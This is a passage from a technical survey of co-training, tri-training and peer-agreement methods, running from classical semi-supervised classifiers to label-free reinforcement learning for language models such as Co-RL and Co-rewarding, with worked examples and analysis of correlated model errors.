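The bootstrap is less attractive for deep neural networks because they need a lot of labelled data, and a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of it. Training three large networks also takes three times as much computing power as training one. In *Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) therefore built one network with three modules on top of a shared part. They made the modules differ from the start through output smearing, which adds random noise to the labels instead of removing examples. Each module can thus learn from all the labelled images, but with slightly different targets.

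The modules become more alike as they train on one another's labels, which makes their agreement less informative. Chen and colleagues periodically fine-tune the modules on the labelled data to restore some diversity, and they discard unstable pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, Tri-net reached an error of 8.3%. With as many labels, Arazo and colleagues' single network reached 11.4% with plain pseudo-labelling and 7.2% with blended images. These figures show that a good remedy for overconfidence could bring self-training to a similar error rate without peers, although they don't isolate the effect of having three modules because the networks and training procedures differed.

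*Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) compares the old algorithms with newer neural methods in language processing. It focuses on domain shift, where the unlabelled text is of a different kind from the labelled text. For example, a program might learn from labelled book reviews and then have to judge reviews of kitchen appliances. Tri-training's error estimate is least trustworthy in this situation.

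Ruder and Plank also proposed a multi-task version of tri-training that takes less time and memory than the classic version, which trains three separate models. In the multi-task version, the three models share most of one network but have separate output layers, and a penalty pushes two of these layers to rely on different features. They tested it on part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). It achieved the best result known at the time for sentiment analysis, but it wasn't consistently the best method. Classic tri-training, with a few additions, outperformed the more recent neural methods.

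In both neural designs, the classifiers share most of their network, which is probably a drawback. If the shared part represents a sarcastic review the same way as a sincere one, all three output layers receive the same misleading input, and the penalty on two of them can't recover the missing information. Separate models require more computation, but each can form its own representation of the text. They still learn from largely the same labelled examples, though, and may all miss the sarcasm.

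## Learners that share one view, and why their progress stops

Tri-training's classifiers differ only because each starts from its own bootstrap sample. The earlier method in Goldman and Zhou's *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data* (2000) used two different learning algorithms instead.

### Different algorithms and different settings

Two algorithms can draw different conclusions from the same labelled emails. A decision tree might classify an email by one or two words, while naive Bayes adds up weak evidence from every word. The tree could then label an email with one suspicious word and fifty harmless ones as spam, while naive Bayes labels it legitimate. But both can still learn the same mistake, as the bootstrapped spam filters did with "invoice".

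Chawla and Karakoulas describe two tests that guard against bad labels in Goldman and Zhou's method. Learner A may label a group of examples for learner B only if A's accuracy on that kind of example is at least as high as B's accuracy. The method uses the lower end of a confidence interval as a cautious estimate of A's accuracy. There must also be enough new labels to make up for their errors, which the method checks using the bound for noisy labels that tri-training later adopted.

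Learners can also differ by using the same algorithm with different settings. For example, one nearest-neighbour learner could use three neighbours and the other twenty. Zhou and Li used different settings in a method for predicting numbers instead of classes.

A program can build two views out of one. *CURL* (Bianco, Ciocca and Cusano, 2015) starts with several sets of image features, such as textures and edge directions. One classifier uses a representation learned from all the features together, and the other uses representations learned from each set separately and then joined. A classifier normally labels an image for its partner only if it is more confident than the partner and its confidence passes a threshold. Bianco and colleagues argue that the two representations are uncorrelated enough for co-training, although both come from the same features.

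### How much the learners must disagree

Wang and Zhou worked out how different two learners need to be, regardless of whether the difference comes from their views, algorithms or settings. In their procedure, each learner labels randomly chosen unlabelled examples for the other and never trains on its own pseudo-labels. They treat random selection as the worst case, because a learner's most confident labels aren't guaranteed to be its most accurate.

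Let a be a learner's starting error, b its partner's error, and d the share of examples on which the retrained learner disagrees with the original partner. If the learner has l true labels and receives m pseudo-labels, then with high probability its error after the first round is at most

a√(1 + m/l) − (m/l)(d − b).

The difference d − b estimates how much the partner can teach, after an allowance for the partner's own mistakes. Since √(1 + m/l) is less than 1 + m/(2l), the bound is below the starting error whenever

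d > b + a/2.

The proof compares how well different rules fit the learner's training set. Suppose the set has 600 true labels and 600 pseudo-labels, and both learners start with an error of 20%. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of these labels.

| Candidate rule | Disagreements with true labels | Disagreements with pseudo-labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0 | 120 | 120 |
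| A rule with 20% error, independent of the partner's | 120 | 192 | 312 |
| An exact copy of the partner | 120 | 0 | 120 |

These are expected counts, and the proof allows for a chance difference of about 170. The independent rule has 192 more disagreements than the true rule, so the learner is unlikely to choose it. But the copy fits as well as the true rule, and would fit better with more than 600 pseudo-labels. It never disagrees with the partner, so the bound gives no assurance about it. A learner with a separate view usually can't copy its partner's rule, because it doesn't see the features the rule uses. A learner with the same features may be able to copy it, unless its algorithm can't produce rules of that form.

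When both learners have a 20% error rate, the threshold for the disagreement d is 30%. Independent errors give a disagreement of 32%, just above the threshold. Retraining on the partner's labels tends to reduce disagreement, so the two original learners must also disagree on more than 30% of examples. They must therefore both be wrong on fewer than 5% of examples, which is less than a quarter of each learner's mistakes. If the error rates differ, the limit is a quarter of the smaller rate.

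Even independent learners can fail this test. If each has an error of 30%, they share 30% of their mistakes by chance alone, which is above a quarter. This is consistent with Blum and Mitchell's theorem, which could start from a predictor that was wrong 40% of the time, because Wang and Zhou's threshold is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Larger batches also relax the threshold. With eight pseudo-labels for each true label, the full formula only requires d to exceed b + a/4. But a larger batch also pushes the learner more strongly toward copying its partner.

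For conditionally independent views and starting errors of at most one sixth, Wang and Zhou show that the condition can hold until the errors have fallen to between half and three quarters of their starting values. If both learners start at 10% error, they reach that point at about 6%. Blum and Mitchell's theorem guarantees any desired accuracy under independence, but Wang and Zhou's analysis doesn't rely on that assumption and guarantees less.

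For learners with a single view, Wang and Zhou prove that suitable pairs of rules exist. Two rules with error rates a and b can disagree on a fraction of the examples between |a − b| and a + b, depending on how many mistakes they share. If both error rates are 20%, the range is 0% to 40%. The proof doesn't show which algorithms will produce a pair near the top of the range.

Their experiments offer some evidence that a learner improves more with a partner it disagrees with more often. Using the page text from Blum and Mitchell's university collection, they paired a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, first with a neural network and then with naive Bayes. The support vector machine disagreed more with naive Bayes and also improved more alongside it, for all three sizes of labelled set they tried. However, the two partners may also have differed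 in the accuracy of their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

### Too few labels, or too many

Wang and Zhou note that a labelled set can be too small as well as too large. With too few labels, the learners are so weak that they fill each other's training sets with errors and can make each other worse. The bound does not rule this out, because two independent learners with 45% error rates disagree on only 49.5% of examples, and the threshold is 67.5%.

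The analysis also assumes a fairly large labelled set. For an algorithm with a thousand candidate rules, a starting error of 20% and a 2% chance of failure, it requires about 576 labels. Blum and Mitchell's experiment used only 12 labels, so the bound doesn't explain why it succeeded, although real learners often need fewer labels than the bound requires.

With too many labeled examples, two learners have little left to teach each other. If each is wrong on 1% of examples, they disagree on at most 2%, so at least 98 of every 100 pseudo-labels match what the learner receiving them would already predict.

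When two equally accurate learners disagree on yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time, so the labels on which they differ aren't especially reliable. A learner that always adopted its partner's answer when they disagreed would replace its old mistakes with an equal number of new ones. It improves only if the correct labels fit a learnable rule better than the wrong ones do, or if the program can tell which learner to trust. Bianco and colleagues try to judge which to trust by using confidence to select labels, but this fails when a learner is confidently wrong.

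### Why the improvement ends

Practitioners had noticed that co-training often stops helping after some rounds and then makes the classifiers worse. Earlier theory didn't predict this because it dealt with conditions under which accuracy could keep rising. Wang and Zhou give a two-part explanation.

Each round of teaching pulls a learner towards the partner that supplied the labels, at least on the newly labelled examples. Suppose the learner retrains on its old training set plus a new batch of examples labelled by its partner. The new rule can't disagree with more of those labels than the old rule did. If it did, the old rule would fit the enlarged training set better, since it already fitted the old part at least as well.

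The partner also changes, however, so the disagreement between the two current learners can rise for a while. When Wang and Zhou started with 12 labels on the university web pages, disagreement grew for several rounds before it fell. They explain that the initial classifiers had learned only a small part of the task, and that each then learned more from its own perspective.

The other part is a convergence theorem. For any tolerance, there is a round after which each learner's predictions change by no more than that tolerance, with high probability. The rate at which the learners disagree converges in the same sense. One reason is that pseudo-labels in this procedure are permanent, so the training set keeps growing. After 50 rounds with batches of equal size, the next batch makes up less than 2% of the training set and can hardly change the rule that fits the whole set.

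The proof assumes that the mixture of examples and labels approaches a fixed distribution. A learner then approaches the rule that fits this distribution. The distribution includes the partner's mistakes, so that rule usually differs from the true one. More unlabelled examples don't remove this error, because the same partner labels them.

The theorem shows only that disagreement settles at some level, which could be above zero. Wang and Zhou argue separately that as learners label more examples for each other, they become so similar that their disagreement falls close to zero. The process then becomes self-training. Wang and Zhou warn that continuing beyond this point brings a high risk of overfitting, where a classifier adapts to the errors in its training set and gets worse on new examples.

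Wang and Zhou tested this on the university pages and on three single-view datasets (chess endgames, mushrooms and tic-tac-toe positions). They averaged 100 runs for each setting and used two different algorithms on the single-view datasets. After the first rounds, disagreement generally fell or levelled off. Error rates tended to level off where disagreement did and to keep falling where it kept falling. Falling disagreement can thus accompany real progress, but without true labels we can't tell from it whether the learners are correcting each other's mistakes or adopting them.

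### Failures, and the difficulty of predicting them

Co-training has more chances to go wrong on a task that needs many training examples. Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, studied one such task, marking the simple noun phrases in a text. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error with classifiers trained on true labels for all the available data. Then the declining quality of the pseudo-labels hindered further improvement. Pierce and Cardie proposed that a person correct the labels during training, which brings back some of the labeling work that co-training was supposed to save.

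In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou turn the two classical assumptions, sufficiency and independence, into measurements that can help judge before a run whether the data suit co-training. They train one classifier on each view and one on both together, and the sufficiency score is the largest of the three error rates. To test independence, they take the examples of one class and try to predict each feature in one view from the other view. The score is the largest improvement over always guessing that feature's most common value. Both scores are zero in the ideal case.

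On the university web pages, where co-training had worked well, the sufficiency score was 0.12 and the independence score 0.15. Du and colleagues then took 30 datasets, each with a single list of features, and split each list at random in 20 ways. Co-training always helped when the sufficiency score was below 0.08 and the independence score below 0.22. All the splits that met these conditions came from two datasets, one on breast cancer and one on skin diseases, so the thresholds may not hold more generally. Across all 600 splits, co-training improved accuracy in 137, reduced it in 132 and made no significant difference in 331.

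They next searched for the split with the lowest sum of the two scores. The search starts from a random split, repeatedly moves whichever feature lowers the sum most to the other view, and stops when no move lowers it further. It repeats this from 20 starting points. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 30, on which co-training with the resulting splits significantly changed accuracy compared with training on the small labelled set alone.

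| How the program split the features | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| By search, using labels for the whole dataset | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| By search, using only the small labelled set | 8 | 17 | 5 |

Du and colleagues chose labelled sets so small that true labels for the unlabelled examples would have raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the many cases without a clear difference.

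The middle row shows that good splits often exist, but a user who has labels for the whole dataset doesn't need co-training. The scores became unreliable when only the small labelled set was used, which usually had fewer than ten examples. The independence score was at or near zero for 28 of the 30 datasets. Because so few examples can rarely reveal any dependence, these scores didn't establish that the views were independent. The sufficiency score ranged from 0.01 to 0.56 and changed greatly with the choice of labelled examples.

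Du and colleagues confirmed the problem on an artificial dataset, which they built by mixing together the features of two independent views with ten features each. The search put all but one feature back in the right view when it had 1,000 labelled examples, but it didn't recover the views when it had 20.

They also compared co-training with expectation-maximisation, which uses one naive Bayes classifier for all the features. On small labelled sets, expectation-maximisation improved accuracy on eight datasets and reduced it on five, the same totals as co-training with the searched split. So a second learner gave no overall advantage when the user had to find the views from a few labels.

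### Neural networks that train each other

Later work applied the idea to neural networks, which can differ even when they have the same design, because training starts from random weights. In deep mutual learning, which Ying Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, two or more networks train at the same time on labelled images. Each network learns from the true labels and from a penalty for predicting different probabilities from its peers. The networks differ only because of their random starting weights and sometimes their design, and the penalty makes their predictions more alike. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained together were more accurate than networks trained alone, both at classifying images and at recognising the same person in different photographs. Because the networks also learn from the true labels throughout training, they can't earn a good score merely by agreeing.

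Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in the same year, is a method for training on data with many wrong labels. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so an example that a network fits poorly early in training is more likely to have a wrong label. In each small batch, each of two networks picks the examples it fits best, and the other network trains on them with their given labels. A network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its selection errors, whereas the other network may select differently. Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of standard image collections and measured accuracy on clean test images. Co-teaching was much more accurate than ordinary training when a large share of the labels was wrong.

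Co-teaching's two networks nevertheless become more similar over time. Xingrui Yu and colleagues measured this in 2019 and proposed a variant, Co-teaching+, which first discards every example on which the networks make the same prediction. From the rest, each network picks the examples it fits best for its partner to train on. This resembles tri-training with disagreement, except that the labels come with the data instead of from other classifiers. The networks stayed less similar than under Co-teaching, and accuracy on clean test images was higher in most of the comparisons. The method still depends on the given labels to decide which of two conflicting predictions to favour.

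Diverse Co-training, published by Yijiang Li and colleagues in 2023, trains two networks to assign every pixel of a photograph to a class, such as "road" or "person". Each network provides pseudo-labels for the other on unlabelled images. Li and colleagues found that networks in earlier methods of this kind became too similar, and they derived a bound on generalisation error that rises as the networks' predictions become more similar. They made the networks differ more in three ways. One network receives ordinary pixels and the other receives a description of the image in terms of frequencies. The networks also train on differently altered copies of each image. In some versions, one is a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring regions, and the other is a transformer, which can relate distant regions directly.

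They reported that, on two standard collections with few labelled images available, their predicted regions overlapped more closely with the true ones than those of earlier methods. Replacing one network with a transformer may also add a stronger learner, so a gain from that change alone wouldn't show that the improvement came from the difference between the networks.

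## How one language model's answers become another's reward

A pretrained language model can often classify a text before it has seen labelled examples of the task, so it can serve as the weak first classifier that co-training needs. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) paired such a model with a much smaller one in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method was ordinary co-training with pseudo-labels and no reinforcement learning, and it had some of co-training's classical limits.

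### Co-training a prompted model

The larger model was GPT-3, which the team could query only for the probabilities of its next word. To classify a film review, they gave GPT-3 a prompt containing one labelled review followed by the new one, and read off the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative". They made four such prompts from four labelled examples, which gave them four predictions for every unlabelled text.

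A prompt can make GPT-3 favor one label regardless of the review. Suppose GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 70% and "Negative" 30% when the review is just "N/A". If a real review then gets 60% and 40%, dividing by the first pair gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the corrected label is negative. The program starts with this correction and an equal weight for each prompt. Co-training then adjusts both, while GPT-3 stays fixed.

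In each round, the combined prompts label the unlabelled texts, and the most confident labels train the last layers of DeBERTa, the smaller model. DeBERTa then labels the texts, and its most reliable labels adjust the corrections and weights. A label from DeBERTa counts as reliable if most of the text's 20 nearest neighbours have the same label. The share of texts selected rises from 50% in the first round to 90% in the fifth. Each round discards the old pseudo-labels, as tri-training does, because Lang and colleagues found that the selected labels often became more accurate over time.

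The two views here are GPT-3's output probabilities and DeBERTa's internal representation. Both come from the same text, so a view is now what one model computes from the example rather than a separate description of it. Lang and colleagues call their views highly dependent and rely on later theory that requires only that the learners differ enough.

They also tried T0, an open model that they could train directly. They left its weights fixed and learned a "soft prompt", a block of 40,960 numbers placed in front of each text. This version used no labelled examples of the task.

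| Larger model and task | Larger model before | Larger model after | DeBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 62.8% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, CB (a similar task with three classes) | 76.8% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3, TREC (what type of answer does a question need?) | 77.2% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| T0, RTE | 68.9% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| T0, CB | 58.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
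| T0, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 56.4% | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The smaller model, DeBERTa, could correct the larger one, GPT-3. In one round on TREC, only 39% of the labels that GPT-3's prompts selected for one class were right. After DeBERTa trained on those labels, 58% of the labels it selected for that class were right.

On BoolQ, the noise came close to the limit in Blum and Mitchell's theorem, which requires the two noise rates to add up to less than 1. After the first round of training, DeBERTa's selected labels were wrong for about a third of the questions in one class and just over 60% of those in the other. Lang and colleagues put the sum at 0.93, and it rose to 0.98 in the labels that T0 selected next. Under the theorem, learning is possible even at 0.98 if the views are independent and there are enough examples, but here the views were dependent and the data limited. On CB with T0,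 the sum at the start was only 0.21, and DeBERTa's first selection was almost entirely correct. But CB has just 250 training texts, and the soft prompt, trained on 112 of them, overfitted. The two models then became almost identical, much as Wang and Zhou's analysis would predict.

The method still used some labels, because Lang and colleagues chose the number of rounds and the share of texts to select with the help of 500 labelled TREC questions. They then used the same settings for every task.

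### Co-RL: two models, two votes

Lang and colleagues' tasks had two to six classes, but a maths problem can have any number as its answer, and a model needs to learn the reasoning that leads to it. Co-RL, the method of Yang and colleagues, therefore turns one model's answer into a reward for the other. Each training step for two models, A and B, works as follows.

1. Both models answer the same question K times, without seeing each other's answers.
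2. The program finds each model's majority answer. In a tie, the answer sampled first wins.
3. Each of A's rollouts earns 1 if its final answer matches B's majority answer and 0 otherwise. B's rollouts earn their rewards in the same way from A's majority answer.
4. GRPO computes the advantages within each model's own group of rollouts and updates the two models separately.

The models share no weights and exchange only final answers, so they can come from different developers and split text into tokens differently. Because A doesn't receive B's reasoning, a lucky guess by B has the same effect on A's reward as a sound derivation of the same answer.

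Take a question whose true answer is 12, with four rollouts per model.

| | Final answers | Majority answer | Target | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 12 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Model B | 12, 12, 12, 20 | 12 | 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A's one right rollout becomes more probable. If A had trained on its own vote, as in TTRL, that rollout would have become less probable. B's target is wrong, but none of B's rollouts match it, so they all get the same reward and the wrong target does no harm.

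B's stray answer was 20. If it had been 15, the same as A's mistake, B's rewards would have been 0, 0, 0 and 1. The wrong rollout would have received +1.73 and the three right ones −0.58 each, so training would have moved A towards B's right answer and B towards A's wrong one. Whether such a pair ends up at 12 or 15 depends on the two models' initial accuracy. It also depends on whether their wrong answers differ, which is more likely for open maths problems than for questions with four options.

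In the main experiments on text, Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model from Alibaba with a Llama model from Meta of similar size. Each model answered every question 12 times. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The models went through them twice, so each question got only two votes per model, and any improvement between the two votes came from updates on other questions as well as on that one.

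A variant called Co-RL+ also gives the two models different wordings of each question. One gets the original, and the other gets a version rewritten by a third model, DeepSeek-R1. For example, a question about the vertical asymptotes of a function becomes one about the temperature of a chemical reaction over time, with the same formula. The rewrites are roughly twice as long as the originals. Yang and colleagues checked 300 of them and found that none changed the answer.

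### Co-rewarding: two wordings or a slow copy

Co-RL requires training two models at once. Zhang and colleagues wanted a similar check from a single policy, and their method, Co-rewarding, has three versions.

Version I uses two wordings of each question. The policy answers each wording eight times, and the majority answer to one becomes the target for the other. The table above would describe this version if A and B were the same policy answering the two wordings, so both updates would apply to the same weights. If the majority answer is 12 for one wording and 15 for the other, the update for each wording pushes the policy towards the other's answer, and the two updates may partly cancel.

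Zhang and colleagues use Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any they trained, to reword the questions. They instruct it to change the wording and the real-world setting but keep the mathematics and the answer the same. If a rewrite changes the answer, both wordings get a wrong target, even if the policy answers both correctly. Both majority answers also come from the current policy. Rewording may remove an error caused by a misread phrase, but a mathematical misunderstanding will probably affect both answers.

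Version II instead takes its targets from a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the policy. At step k, the program sets the teacher's weights to

teacherₖ = αₖ · teacherₖ₋₁ + (1 − αₖ) · policyₖ,

where αₖ rises along a cosine curve from 0.99 to 0.9999. The teacher moves about 1% of the way towards the policy at each early step and about 0.01% at each late one. On the MATH questions, the runs lasted roughly 200 steps. The average step is then about 0.5%, so at the end the starting model still accounts for about e^(−1), or more than a third, of the teacher's weights.

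The policy and the teacher each answer a question eight times, and the policy earns 1 for each answer that matches the teacher's majority answer. If the policy started answering every question with "0", it would earn the full reward under its own vote. The teacher changes slowly and still answers as earlier policies did, so most of the zeros earn nothing. This helps while the policy still gives some other answers, but if it answers only "0", none of its answers match the teacher's and the reward can't distinguish between them. Any mistake that the starting model made consistently will also appear in the teacher's vote.

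Zhang and colleagues reuse GRPO's reference model as the teacher, so version II needs extra rollouts but no additional model. This slightly changes the penalty, which now discourages the policy from drifting away from a moving average of itself instead of a fixed starting point.

Version III combines the two ideas. The teacher answers both wordings, and its majority answer to one is the policy's target for the other.

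In version I, the target comes from the policy that is learning, so the method isn't strictly a peer-agreement reward. Version II has a separate teacher, but it descends from the same model and follows it. Neither version has the kind of difference between learners that Co-RL gets by pairing models from two families.

### Rewards and weights without a vote

A vote reduces all of a model's answers to one string and every comparison to a 0 or a 1. Two other methods use probabilities instead. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let several models answer in turn. The first receives only the question x, and each later model also receives the earlier responses. The last model's response, y_N, serves as the pooled answer, though it isn't a vote because the last model can ignore the earlier responses.

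For each earlier model i with response yᵢ, the program then computes

rᵢ = log pᵢ(y_N | x, yᵢ) − log pᵢ(y_N | x),

where pᵢ is the probability that model i assigns. This is the pointwise mutual information between the two responses, and it measures how much the model's own response helps it predict the pooled answer. The program turns rᵢ into a weight between 0 and 1,

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(rᵢ/τ)), with τ = 3,

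and trains the model on its own response with the usual next-word loss multiplied by wᵢ. The last model trains on y_N with full weight.

A response that doesn't change the probability of the pooled answer gets a weight of 0.5, and one that makes the pooled answer 20 times more likely gets 0.27. Weights quickly become extreme as the pooled answer gets longer. If it has 100 tokens and the response makes each one 20% more likely, rᵢ is about 18 and the weight is 0.002.

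Feng and colleagues explain that a model already in line with the group should change little, while a misaligned response needs more correction. The loss in their published algorithm doesn't obviously do this. It gives the largest weights to the responses that help least in predicting the pooled answer, and training on a response makes it more probable, so the model learns to repeat those responses. Any correction has to come indirectly. Models later in the order have read the others' responses and may have fixed mistakes in them, and the last model trains on the pooled answer itself. The order changes at random before each of the five passes through the data, but with three models, a given one still has a 13% chance of never being last. Feng and colleagues report modest gains in accuracy, but their explanation for those gains remains doubtful.

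Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, address tasks without a single right answer. If the instruction is to write a polite refusal, hardly any two responses will be identical, so there is no majority answer. They use a second model, the verifier, and reward the policy for text that the verifier finds likely. The token yₜ at position t earns

rₜ = log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

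where q is the verifier's probability. A token with a probability of 50% earns −0.69 and one with a probability of 1% earns −4.6. Instead of giving every token of a rollout the same advantage, the program compares the rollouts at each position separately, so one sentence can gain while another in the same response loses.

The two models may split words into tokens differently. If so, the program divides each verifier token's score among the policy's tokens in proportion to their character counts. For example, if the verifier treats "unhappy" as one token with a score of −2.1 and the policy splits it into "un" and "happy", then "un" gets −0.6 and "happy" gets −1.5.

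This reward measures how predictable a response is, not how good it is. Suppose the verifier assigns a probability of 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no". A policy that answers in these proportions earns −0.67 on average, while one that always answers "yes" earns −0.51. In its pure form, the reward favours whichever response is most likely under the verifier. Because responses are compared position by position, the tenth word of one, which may complete a stock phrase, is compared with the tenth word of another, which may begin a new thought. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the token-level reward as a heuristic and concede that the policy could drift towards the verifier's style or lose variety. They saw neither, but they tested only small models and didn't train for long. Repetition may be a further risk, since repeated phrases are usually easy for a second language model to predict too.

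The verifier stays fixed while the policy trains, so Cross-Model Entropy is closer to training a student on a teacher's preferences than to co-training, in which both models learn.

### What corresponds to what

Only some of these teams started from co-training. Yang and colleagues cite Blum and Mitchell for the idea that models trained on two views of the data can train each other, and Diverse Co-training for the danger of views that are too similar. They don't cite tri-training. Yijiang Li, who led Diverse Co-training, an earlier work on images, also led Co-RL. Feng and colleagues cite Yarowsky, co-training and tri-training, and object that such methods rely on fixed views or confidence thresholds. They take their score from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to get honest reports when nobody can check the truth.

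Zhang and colleagues credit SimCLR, which trains a network to represent two altered copies of an image similarly, and BYOL and DINO, in which a network learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself. They also credit Co-teaching, which shares an author, Bo Han, with Co-rewarding. They don't cite Blum and Mitchell. Gorbett and Shirazi don't cite co-training either, and present their reward as an alternative to a model's own votes and confidence.

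| | Classical methods | Co-RL | Co-rewarding | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | One of two descriptions of an example; tri-training has only one | The same question for every model; a rewording for one of them in Co-RL+ | A question and its rewording (I and III); one wording (II) | The question plus any earlier responses |
| Learner | Two or three classifiers | Two or three language models | One policy, with a slow copy in II and III | Three language models |
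| Pseudo-label | A class | Another model's majority answer | The majority answer to the other wording (I), from the slow copy (II), or both (III) | The model's own response, weighted by how well it predicts the last model's |
| Labelled seed | A small labelled set | None; the pretrained models' existing ability | None; the pretrained model's existing ability | None; the pretrained models' existing ability |
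| Selection of confident examples | The most confident labels, or those on which two classifiers agree | No test of the target | No test of the target | No selection, only weights |
| Stopping rule | A set number of rounds, or when no classifier changes | Two passes through the questions | A set number of steps | Five passes through the questions |

The largest change is hard to see from the row for the labelled seed. In the classical methods, the labelled examples determine which of several equally consistent rules the learners adopt, whereas in the reward methods this depends on what the models learned before.

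The reward methods also don't include a check for when the learners stop helping each other. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 questions with known answers to monitor training, but such a set isn't available for a task without an answer key.

### Fresh targets and missing updates

Co-RL and Co-rewarding compute each target during training and discard it after use. An early mistake has a lasting effect on the weights, but it isn't stored in a growing training set the way it was in Blum and Mitchell's program. Wang and Zhou's argument that training stabilizes relied partly on such a set. Co-RL has no growing set to slow its training, only whatever schedule reduces the size of its updates.

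In Co-RL, a pseudo-label can only favour some of the learner's sampled answers over others. If all 12 of A's rollouts match the pseudo-label, or none do, the reward produces no update. A classifier, by contrast, can train directly on a label it would never have predicted, and tri-training with disagreement selects such labels.

The second case limits what A can learn from B. If A reaches B's answer in 5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one match among 12 rollouts is 46%. At 1%, it falls to 11%. When exactly one rollout matches, it gets a large advantage of +3.3. But if A always gets a question wrong, a partner that always gets it right doesn't help, and A can improve on that question only through what it learns from other questions.

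Co-training selects examples on which the teacher is confident, whereas Co-RL in effect selects questions on which some of the learner's answers match the target and others don't, however unsure the teacher is. If B gives 12 different answers, the first one sampled still becomes A's target. This often does little harm, because A is unlikely to produce the same arbitrary answer. But a common wrong answer that wins B's vote by three rollouts to two counts as much as a unanimous one, and A may well produce it too.

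### Three models in a ring

Tri-training's acceptance test needs labelled examples, so Co-RL can't use it. Co-RL's three-model version also doesn't use agreement between two teachers, although that needs no labels.

Yang and colleagues arrange the three models in a ring, where A supplies the targets for B, B for C, and C for A. Suppose the majority answer is 12 for both A and B and 15 for C, and 12 is right. Tri-training would teach 12 to C, because A and B agree, but it would teach nothing to A or B, because each has two teachers that disagree. The ring also gives C the right target, from B, and does the same for B, from A, but it gives A the wrong target, 15, from C.

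The ring's advantage is that every question gives every model a target, but more labels aren't always more useful. By the measure behind tri-training's acceptance test, 100 yes-or-no labels from one teacher with a 20% error rate score 36. Two such teachers with independent errors would agree on 68 of the 100 labels, and those 68 score 53. The measure assumes a learner that fits random label errors, so it is only a rough guide for GRPO.

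Yang and colleagues present the ring as a proof of concept and leave other arrangements of models to future work. Adding tri-training's agreement rule would take little extra computation, because all three models already answer every question. The program would only have to compare two models' majority answers and skip the third model's update when those answers differ.

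## Whether language models make independent errors

A peer's answers can correct a language model only on questions where the peer is right and the model is wrong. Yang and colleagues expect separately trained models to differ in this way often enough to give each other a "sufficiently independent" signal. Independence can mean three things here, and only one resembles what the classical proofs assume.

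### Three meanings of independence

Separately sampled answers to the same question are independent given the question and the model weights, because each draw uses fresh random numbers. This holds whether the answers come from two different models or from one model sampled twice. Yang and colleagues assume only this kind of independence in their analysis of training on a single question.

Models can also be independent in the sense that they share no parameters, as in Co-RL, but separate weights don't guarantee different behaviour. One version of Co-RL starts from two copies of the same pretrained model. The copies tend to get the same questions wrong for the same reasons until their updates diverge.

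Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes independence given the label. For two language models, A and B, this means that among questions with the same right answer, B is no more likely to be wrong when A is wrong than when A is right. Open maths problems seldom share an answer, so researchers usually pool all questions and check whether the models fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. No sampling procedure can create this independence, because it depends on what the models have learned.

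Suppose half the questions in a collection are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 90% chance of being right on an easy question and a 30% chance on a hard one, so each is right 60% of the time overall. Although their answers to any one question are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. If their errors were independent across the whole collection, both would be wrong on 16%.

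*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of dependence for models that make rough estimates of quantities. Within a question and a run, the errors of separate draws from a model had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Across questions, draws from different models had a correlation of 0.59. If N draws have an average correlation of r, they are worth

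N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones, so 30 draws were worth only 1.65.

Unlike the web page classifiers in co-training, two language models given the same question share one view, so any difference between their answers comes from the models or from chance. Rewording the question doesn't add a second view, because a faithful rewrite contains no new evidence about the answer.

### What a shared answer is worth

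Take yes-or-no questions and two models that are each right on 60% of them. The next table compares three levels of joint failure.

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Shared answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 48% | 16% | 69% |
| Both wrong on 30% of questions | 50% | 20% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Identical | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

If each model gives one answer and is rewarded for matching the other, the last column is also the share of rewarded answers that are right. That share is nine points above a single model's accuracy when errors are independent, but only 2.5 points above it when both models are wrong on 30% of questions.

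Questions with more possible answers are more forgiving, because two wrong models can contradict each other. Let s be the share of jointly failed questions on which both models give the same wrong answer. The share of matching answers that are right is then

both right / (both right + s × both wrong).

| How the models choose wrong answers | s | Independent errors | Both wrong on 30% of questions |
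|---|---|---|---|
| Only one wrong answer exists | 100% | 69% | 62.5% |
| At random, four options | 33% | 87% | 83% |
| At random, ten options | 11% | 95% | 94% |

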